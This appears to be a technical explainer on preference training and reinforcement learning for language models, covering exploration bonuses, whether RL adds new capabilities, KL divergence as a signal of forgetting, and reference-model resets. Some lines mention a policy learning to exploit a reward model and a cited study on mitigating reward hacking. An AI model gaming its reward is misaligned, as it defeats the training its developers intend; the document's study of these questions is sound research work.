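Low entropy is still a useful warning. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO, mostly on maths, programming and puzzles with checkable answers. GRPO learns little when the samples for a prompt are all alike. Early in training, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 made rewards and scores on competition maths fall, while a temperature of 1.2 gave steady progress. But limiting how strongly an update could penalize bad samples raised entropy without improving learning.

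Both pass@k and best-of-k quality can become inflated as $k$ grows. For pass@k, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that large sampling budgets can produce correct answers by accident when there are few possible answers. Best-of-k quality can be inflated by the judge's errors. If eight responses are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed, the highest of the eight scores will be 1.4 standard deviations too high on average. One remedy is to have one judge pick the best response and another score it. The sampling temperature and $k$ should also stay the same across checkpoints, because changing either can change the result even if the model stays the same.

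### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues derived their result on the efficiency of on-policy DPO by tracking coverage through the rounds. In their model, each response has a fixed list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and the policy reweights the starting model according to them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

The target policy, with parameters $\theta^*$, maximizes the KL-regularized objective. Coverage, $C$, is the smallest number such that, in every direction of the feature space, the variance of the target policy's responses is at most $C$ times the variance of the current policy's responses. If the current policy's responses hardly differ in some respect, such as how direct they are, $C$ is large, and comparing those responses reveals little about how direct raters want answers to be.

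Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and $\theta^*$ after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$. If every round uses $n$ fresh comparisons, then with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$r_{k+1}^2\;\le\;\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

where $A$ depends on the number of features, the strength of the KL penalty and similar constants. With a large enough $n$, each round therefore improves coverage for the next.

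A general upper bound is $C(r)\le e^{2r}$. If both bounds are exact and the policy starts at a distance of 2 with $A/n=0.01$, the distance falls to 0.74, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over four rounds. Drawing all four batches from the starting model would reduce it only to 0.37. With batches a tenth of the size, however, the guaranteed distance after the first round is 2.3, which is worse than at the start, and later rounds don't reduce it.

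Kim and colleagues prove the general version of this pattern. Once the batch size exceeds a threshold set by the initial coverage, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size. If the starting model rarely writes good responses, on-policy sampling therefore still requires many samples, but the team has to collect them far fewer times. Kim and colleagues suggest larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

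The proof requires a ranker without systematic errors, a target that the features can express, enough variation in the target's responses, and coverage that worsens fairly smoothly with distance. A real language model's features change as it trains, so a team can't use the theorem to calculate a batch size.

The experiments fit the theory. With a reward model as the ranker, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0 percent to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 percent. Three passes over samples from the starting model reached 41.3 percent. The shrinking gains across rounds are consistent with fast convergence, but also with many other training processes. The experiments tracked win rates and reward scores but did not measure coverage.

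### Exploration bonuses, and whether a policy needs one

If good responses are too rare to appear in a first batch of feasible size, a policy that samples only from itself may not find them. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) proves this for a prompt with two possible responses, where the reference policy almost never produces the better one. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the objective for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one comparison each. This is about six rounds at $\beta=0.05$ but about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A small $\beta$ makes the problem worse because it allows the optimal policy to depend on responses that the reference almost never produces.

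Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round it samples one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy, gets a preference label for the pair, and computes the next policy from all the pairs so far:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\Big\{\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i\le t}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\Big\}$$

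The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, with $\hat r_\pi$ the implicit reward. The first sum is the exploration bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Minimizing the first sum shifts probability from the reference policy's typical responses to others. The DPO loss counteracts this where comparisons have shown the typical responses to be good. The principle behind the bonus is called optimism, which means treating untested responses as if they might be excellent and letting the next labels correct any mistakes. XPO raises novelty by design, so a rise in novelty is not evidence that the exploration is improving the policy.

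The number of rounds that XPO needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover the candidate policies, not on how well the reference policy covers them. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* finds this weakness in all earlier online methods and removes it with a different algorithm. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants without an exploration bonus while using significantly less preference data.

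Some exploration bonuses don't increase exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examined a common kind that favors reward models under which the best achievable value of the objective is high. They proved that, under a KL penalty, this bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus. The reward model can increase the bonus by adding a constant to every score, which changes neither its rankings nor the policy trained on it. Their corrected bonus generally outperformed iterative training without one, and they confirmed that the new policy sampled more responses that were improbable under the reference policy. Measuring how often the policy samples such responses is the right way to check whether a bonus works as intended, but it has to be paired with a measure of quality.

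#### The case for plain sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, that no bonus is necessary. Their algorithm fits a preference model to the data so far, computes the optimal policy for that model, and samples from that policy without allowing for uncertainty. Its total shortfall from the optimum over $T$ rounds grows only with $\log T$.

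The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise or lower a response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference. The reference therefore gives some probability to every response the optimal policy can produce, so ordinary sampling will eventually produce it too.

The word "eventually" explains most of the disagreement. The bound of Wu and colleagues contains the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$, about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about $3\times10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$. Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can need a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$ when $\beta$ is small. So plain sampling is enough when the penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that already writes good responses, and an exploration bonus helps most when the penalty is weak and good responses are rare.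 The greedy algorithm also draws one response of each pair from the reference, as XPO does, so it is not purely on-policy.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to preferences that no single reward can describe, such as those of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats, after accounting for the KL penalty. The paper proves that INPO, a standard iterative method, can need exponentially many samples in $1/\beta$, and that a method that explicitly searches for poorly covered responses avoids this exponential dependence.

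They also tested a simplified version, DENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model as the ranker. At the default step size, DENPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 44.3 percent, against 45.8 for INPO. When they made the steps eight times larger and the KL penalty four times weaker, DENPO rose to 47.9 and INPO fell to 26.8, below the untrained model's 28.6. DENPO also has a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from exploration and how much from stability.

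### New solutions or known ones

Researchers have long disagreed about whether reinforcement learning finds any new solutions or only makes known ones more frequent. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, mainly maths and programming, where pass@k is easy to measure. None of the experiments below tested training on human preferences.

Much of the dispute stems from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and took up to about 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models scored higher when $k$, the number of samples per problem, was small, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percent ahead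 at $k=128$. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already probable under the original models, so these samples were not novel in the sense defined above. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended what it could solve.

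Two papers from autumn 2026 largely agree that reinforcement learning adds little or nothing to what a model can already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem. The paper allows, however, that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes more bluntly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. Its trained Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 percentage points at pass@1 but fell from 0.667 to 0.633 at pass@64. That drop is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it would equal one problem on a 30-problem test such as a year's AIME competition.

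A common reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu and colleagues trained a model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, in eight stages with several resets of the reference policy. Average scores rose by 14.7 percent on maths, 13.9 on programming, 25.1 on science questions, 18.1 on instruction-following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in the wrong tags. The model often made no meaningful progress on several of the harder kinds of puzzle. The run shows that improvement can continue for a long time, but the scores are averages over single attempts, so they can't show whether the starting model would have found the same solutions in a few hundred tries.

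*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) has more direct evidence of expansion. When reinforcement learning started straight from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on what it could already do. The paper explains that the fine-tuned model had less left to discover because it had already seen the solutions. If that is right, whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do depends as much on the earlier training as on the algorithm. However, 32 samples is a small number, and Yue and colleagues often saw the original model catch up only with more samples.

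*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training tends to get stuck. When every sample for a problem fails, all the samples get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem, yet these are the problems that need a new approach. The paper addresses this by ordering the training problems in a curriculum. Preference training does not have this limitation because a ranker can always pick the better of two failures. In principle, this lets a policy improve gradually from bad answers to good ones, but the loss can also keep falling on prompts where the policy has not yet written an acceptable answer.

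The dispute is partly about what "new" means. If the original model gives a solution a probability of one in a million, 1,024 samples have about a 0.1% chance of including it, so the model would appear unable to find it. A training run that makes this solution common has found something new for any practical purpose.

A team can apply the same standard to preference training by drawing, say, 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and having one judge pick the best. A second judge then compares that response with a single sample from the current policy. If the current policy usually wins, it is producing answers that the starting model would not have produced in 64 samples. If it usually loses, the starting model could already produce the better answers, though the round may still have been worth running because users see one response, not the best of 64.

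## What KL divergence says about forgetting, and what it leaves out

Measuring KL divergence from an earlier model takes much less compute than drawing and judging 64 samples per prompt, and most preference-training software already logs it. Several experiments support treating a rise in KL divergence as a warning of forgetting, although nearly all of them used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, not training on human preferences.

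### Two directions, and different prompts

A current policy $\pi$ and a starting model $\pi_0$ have two KL divergences for each prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The preference-training objective penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, which is an average over the policy's samples. It equals their average novelty (summed over tokens) minus the policy's entropy, so it rises when the samples become more novel, but also when they become less varied. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is an average over the starting model's samples, so it is high when the policy has made those samples much less probable.

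The "concentrated" policy from the previous section started from a model that wrote an excellent response 10 percent of the time, a decent one 40 percent and a poor one 50 percent, and training left only the decent one. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is a modest 0.92 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is infinite because the policy never writes the excellent response. An infinite $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is not a reliable sign of forgetting, though, because it is also infinite for the "explored" policy, which had only stopped writing the poor response.

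The names "forward" and "reverse" KL cause confusion because papers apply them to different pairs of distributions, so giving the formula is safer. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses "forward" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, while *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy that training aims for.

The measured divergence also depends on the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues measured $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ on prompts from the new task, and Chen, Razin and colleagues measured it on 100 evaluation examples. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, measured it on benchmarks for older abilities. Dashboards normally show the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, on training prompts.

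### Estimating KL from samples

The simplest estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ averages the log-ratio over a batch of the policy's responses. Single values can be negative, which makes the average noisy. *Scaling Up RL* uses a common alternative that is never negative:

$$\rho-\log\rho-1,\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This has the same expected value as the plain log-ratio as long as $\rho$ averages to one over the policy's samples, which happens only if the policy can still produce every response the reference can. For the concentrated policy, every sample is the decent response, so $\rho$ is always 0.4 and the estimate is 0.32 nats instead of 0.92. A real language model seldom assigns a response exactly zero probability, but a finite batch will miss responses that are rare enough. The plain average of the log-ratio is therefore safer for monitoring a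 policy that may have narrowed.

Estimating $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ requires samples from the starting model. A team can draw these once, save them, and compute their log-probability under each new checkpoint. The estimate is the average fall in log-probability from the starting model to the checkpoint. If the starting model also wrote the responses in the human-labelled pairs, the usual log-probability curves on that dataset measure nearly the same thing.

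Log-ratios add up over tokens, so tasks with long answers tend to have larger divergences. A KL of 40 nats on one task and 4 on another does not mean that the policy changed ten times as much on the first.

### The evidence that distance predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths problems, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. On each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. For maths and chemistry, stronger models wrote the supervised answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The reinforcement learning rewarded success and had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following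 and programming.

They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on the old benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lowered the old scores much more, especially in maths, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. Larger models did no better on chemistry, where supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters faced the same trade-off.

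To find out what caused the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task small enough to run hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to give each handwritten digit any label of the same parity. A picture of a 4, for example, could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

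On the digits, forgetting plotted against $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ fell on a single curve for runs with both methods. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 percent of the variance in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ did nearly as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

In the language models, the fit with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates and point out that the fit's errors average to zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it does not rule out other causes of forgetting.

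Their most convincing test used an "oracle distribution", which is the perfectly accurate set of label probabilities closest to the starting network's own for each digit. It gives labels of the wrong parity zero probability and rescales the others to add up to one. Supervised training on labels drawn from this distribution forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the final policy rather than on the algorithm used to reach it.

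### Why on-policy updates stay close

Suppose a starting model gives a plain correct answer with probability 0.5, a better-explained correct answer with probability 0.25 and a wrong answer with probability 0.25. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness samples from these answers, removes probability from the wrong one and keeps the ratio of the other two the same. In the ideal case it ends at (0.67, 0.33, 0), where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is 0.29 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use the better-explained answer ends at (0, 1, 0), which is also always correct but has a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the starting model.

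Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version, in which policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ among those that always succeed. The proof assumes that the set of policies has a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack. It also concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, whereas the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the experimental result.

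Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on chemistry with four methods:

| Method | Samples from the current policy | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE on correct answers only | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | High |

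SimPO is an offline preference loss, related to DPO but without a reference policy. Its result is the paper's closest evidence on preference optimization, and it suggests that offline preference training can cause about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. However, the training pairs consisted of correct and incorrect answers, not answers ranked by people. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not test methods that train on slightly outdated samples, as iterative DPO does within each round.

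#### How fresh the data has to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks, on maths and on safety. After training on general knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 38.5 percentage points on other tasks with supervised fine-tuning, and nothing with GRPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures chat ability, fell from 41.6 percent to 11.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 41.2 percent after GRPO.

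Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Training with plain REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison of each answer with the group average, also caused little forgetting in most cases. The likely reason both methods cause little forgetting is therefore that they train on on-policy samples.

This result is surprising in one way, because the two training objectives suggest that KL-regularized reinforcement learning would forget more than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which heavily penalizes a policy for missing anything that the target $\pi^*$ contains. KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which allows a policy to concentrate on one part of the target and assign little probability to the rest.

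Chen, Razin and colleagues resolved the puzzle with a simulation in which one bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to move away from the old curve to reach the new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 of the overlap with the new curve, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective. In this case, the supervised objective caused less forgetting, as expected.

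They then gave the policy two bell curves, one near the old knowledge and a spare one in between. Under the supervised objective, the policy moved probability out of the old curve to cover the new data, and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Under the reinforcement-learning objective, samples from the old curve already fitted the target, so the updates changed that curve little and mostly moved the spare one to the right. Chen, Razin and colleagues argue that language models resemble this two-curve policy because they already have many separate behaviours. But when they put the new task further away, the policy began to forget under reinforcement learning as well.

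The target also matters in such models. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar two-curve model, supervised training on new data alone reaches its optimum when the old behaviour has zero weight. The reinforcement-learning objective's target already includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) accordingly warns that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the direction of KL.

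In *Retaining by Doing*, Qwen models forgot severely when they trained on their own correct answers, all sampled before training began. When they sampled new answers at the start of each epoch, they matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task with little or no forgetting. This is the paper's most useful result for iterative training, because iterative preference optimization draws new samples on much the same schedule and so may get the same protection. None of these studies tested this with preference pairs.

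### Where the prediction fails

The link between KL and forgetting was much weaker in the models that Chen, Razin and colleagues trained. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would have an $R^2$ of about 0.27. The table shows their results for the two smallest models after training on general knowledge. "Self-generated" means correct answers that the model wrote before training.

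| Model | Training | KL from the starting model (nats) | Average loss on other tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Supervised, self-generated | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Supervised, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Supervised, self-generated | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |

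GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest performance loss for each model, as *RL's Razor* predicts. Between the two supervised methods, however, the one with the higher KL caused less forgetting. The Llama model lost almost nothing at 4.1 nats, while the Qwen model lost 14 points at 3.0 nats, so a KL threshold that works for one model can fail badly for another.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued from the result with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ than the supervised model but did better on older tasks. It also retained about 68 percent of the attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information between tokens) that the original model had relied on for the science task, compared with 52 percent for the supervised model. This is not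 a direct counterexample to *RL's Razor*, which measures KL on the new task, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. But it does show that the relationship between KL and forgetting can't be assumed to hold when KL is measured on different prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model that had imitated a larger Qwen model scored higher on a set of hard science questions outside the training data than the models trained with reinforcement learning. A Gemma model that had imitated the same teacher forgot far more. This fits the distance account, because answers from a related model are probably closer to what the student already writes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that on-policy training can cause forgetting even on its own training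 prompts.

#### Forgetting and collapse under self-distillation

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) is a sharper test of whether on-policy data is enough. The policy generates a response, and a teacher scores each token. The teacher is a second copy of the model that is given extra information, such as a correct solution or feedback on the attempt. Training then moves the policy's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

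*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reported a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than with GRPO. After training on programming problems, the model solved 48.8 percent of them with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO. Its average on other benchmarks fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained on maths, science, tool use and programming in sequence. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised accuracy on competition maths from 32.7 to 56.4 percent in the first stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's maths accuracy had fallen to 34.4 percent, and its accuracy on tool use was 9.9 percent, down from 48.9 before training. When the teacher instead took on 5 percent of the policy's weights at every step, the model collapsed after the third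 stage and scored close to zero from then on. GRPO ended above the starting model in every category.

Both methods trained on samples from the current policy, so on-policy sampling can't explain the difference. The theorem that Wang and colleagues offer brings the explanation back to distance. Let $P_B$ be the policy that matches the teacher, and let $Q$ be the policy closest to the starting model $P_0$ among all those with the same success rate as $P_B$. Their result is equivalent to

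$$\mathrm{KL}(P_B\,\|\,P_0)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)+\mathrm{KL}(P_B\,\|\,Q)$$

The last term is the extra distance from copying the teacher's particular wording, format and reasoning when other answers would have succeeded just as often. In the three-answer example, the 1.39 nats for the move to (0, 1, 0) split the same way. Always being correct requires 0.29 nats, and the other 1.10 come from giving only one of the two correct answers.

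The experiments support this only indirectly. Wang and colleagues found that SDPO changed the weights and the embeddings of the responses more than GRPO did, but Shenfeld and colleagues had found that weight changes predict forgetting poorly. In single-domain runs, performance also fell most on tasks of intermediate similarity to the training data. After SDPO training on maths, accuracy on hard science questions fell from 62.9 to 58.7 percent, while tool use, a less similar task, improved slightly. The average distance on training prompts does not indicate which other abilities will suffer.

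### Distance without direction

Even a perfect predictor of forgetting would leave the team's question about its second round half answered, because productive exploration also increases KL. In the three-answer example, the reference gives the plain, better-explained and wrong answers probabilities of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Training could lead to either of these policies:

| Policy | Plain | Better-explained | Wrong | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ policy) |
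|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Degraded | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

KL divergence from the reference, in either direction, can be the same for a policy that usually gives the best answer and one that is usually wrong. It depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't change if a policy swaps the probabilities of two responses that are equally likely under the reference.

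Averaging KL over prompts also hides large changes on a few of them. A policy that moves 0.1 nats on every prompt has the same mean KL as one that moves 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and doesn't change on the rest. The second policy may have lost a specific ability, or learned to exploit the reward model on a specific kind of request. Plotting the distribution over prompts, or at least its highest percentile, reveals such cases, and the outputs on those prompts are the ones most worth reading.

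KL is more useful for choosing between checkpoints that do equally well by the intended standard. If two checkpoints win the same share of comparisons and one is much closer to the starting model, *RL's Razor* gives a reason to prefer the closer one.

### What a KL penalty does to the curve

A KL penalty makes the KL curve harder to interpret, because the curve then depends on the penalty strength the team chose as well as on what the policy learns. In the earlier example of two equally probable responses whose rewards differ by 0.5, the optimal policy with $\beta=0.1$ writes the better one 99 percent of the time, at a KL of 0.65 nats. With $\beta=0.5$, it does so 73 percent of the time, at a KL of 0.11 nats. A run with the stronger penalty levels off early even with the same samples and reward model. A flat KL curve may therefore mean that reward and penalty are balanced, rather than that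 the policy has run out of improvements or that its old abilities are safe.

The usual penalty also limits only one direction of the divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which stayed at 0.92 nats when the concentrated policy lost all its excellent responses. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ on saved samples is a useful second curve partly because training does not act on it directly.

### Resetting the reference

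When a team replaces the reference with the current policy at the end of a round, the KL curve drops to zero even though the policy's weights have not changed. If the degraded policy above becomes the new reference, its KL is zero, but it still gives the wrong answer 70 percent of the time.

When the reference model is repeatedly reset to the current policy, the KL divergence measured in each round can keep shrinking even as the policy moves far from where it started. The next table continues the two-response example with $\beta=0.5$ and a reset after every round, assuming that each round reaches its optimum.

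| Round | Probability of the higher-scoring response | KL from the round's reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.65 |

The dashboard would show a policy that has almost stopped moving, and even the sum of its five readings, 0.23 nats, is about a third of the true distance from the original reference. The final policy is exactly the one that a single round with $\beta=0.1$ would have produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that, if every round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds with a moving reference and a penalty of $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one round with the original reference and a penalty of $\beta/k$.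 Resets therefore weaken the effective penalty further with each round, whether or not the reward model is reliable enough to justify it.

#### Evidence that resets help

Teams reset the reference because doing so can improve results. *Scaling Up RL* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter run in which the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss and the updates became smaller. When the researchers simply extended the first stage, scores on a set of competitive programming problems fell sharply. At other times, gains levelled off while KL suddenly spiked. The researchers then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and training continued to improve.

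It is unclear how much of this came from the new reference, because every reset also cleared the optimizer state. Several later stages also made other changes, such as adding new training data, a penalty for answers that never end, or more samples per prompt. The second stage kept the first stage's settings, so it is the cleanest case, but it still lacks a comparison with a run that cleared only the optimizer state.

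Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on RLHF for summarization. A separate "gold" reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the final summaries in place of human raters. The table gives each model's win rate against reference summaries, in percent.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
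| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO, with resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets added 8 to 16 points in three of the four models with GRPO, but changed the result by less than two points in either direction with DPO. The DPO runs trained on a fixed set of pairs, so they don't show what resets would do for teams that use DPO with new samples each round.

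A weaker penalty does not seem to fully explain the benefit of resets. Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference and tried a range of fixed $\beta$ values on Pythia 1B, but none matched the resets. They also tried dividing $\beta$ by the number of the current stage, which in theory gives each stage the same optimal policy as the corresponding stage with resets. This schedule beat a fixed penalty but still did worse than the resets.

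Their explanation is based on the path training takes rather than its endpoint. Within each stage, the reward rose and then levelled off. As training continued, the gradients shrank, small changes to the weights lowered the reward less, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own outputs. The next stage then started from a region where the reward model was more reliable, and the new reference helped keep the policy there. This suggests that resetting as soon as the reward stops rising is too early. In their tests, longer stages generally worked better but required more training.

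The benefit of resets did not carry over to every task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets scored higher than an ordinary KL penalty with a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4 percent against 16.9), but lower with 1.5 billion parameters (27.1 against 27.6) and 3 billion (49.2 against 52.8). These studies also do not show that resets preserve older abilities. Ackermann and colleagues measured only response quality on the training task, and the benchmarks in *Scaling Up RL* covered the same domains as its training data.

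#### Logging distance to a fixed model

A team that resets its reference model should also log the policy's KL divergence from a fixed model, normally the one from before the first round. This requires keeping a copy of the fixed model and running it on a sample of the policy's outputs at each checkpoint. Running the policy on saved responses from the fixed model gives the KL divergence in the other direction with little extra computation. The prompts and sampling settings should stay the same throughout the run. Some prompts should come from outside the training tasks, with their results plotted separately.

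Adding up the distances from each round doesn't reliably give the distance from the starting model. The sum was far too low in the example with five resets, but it can also be too high. If a policy moves from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) in one round and back in the next, the two distances are 0.45 and 0.43 nats, but its final distance from the starting model is zero.

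## Splitting an average curve into gains and losses

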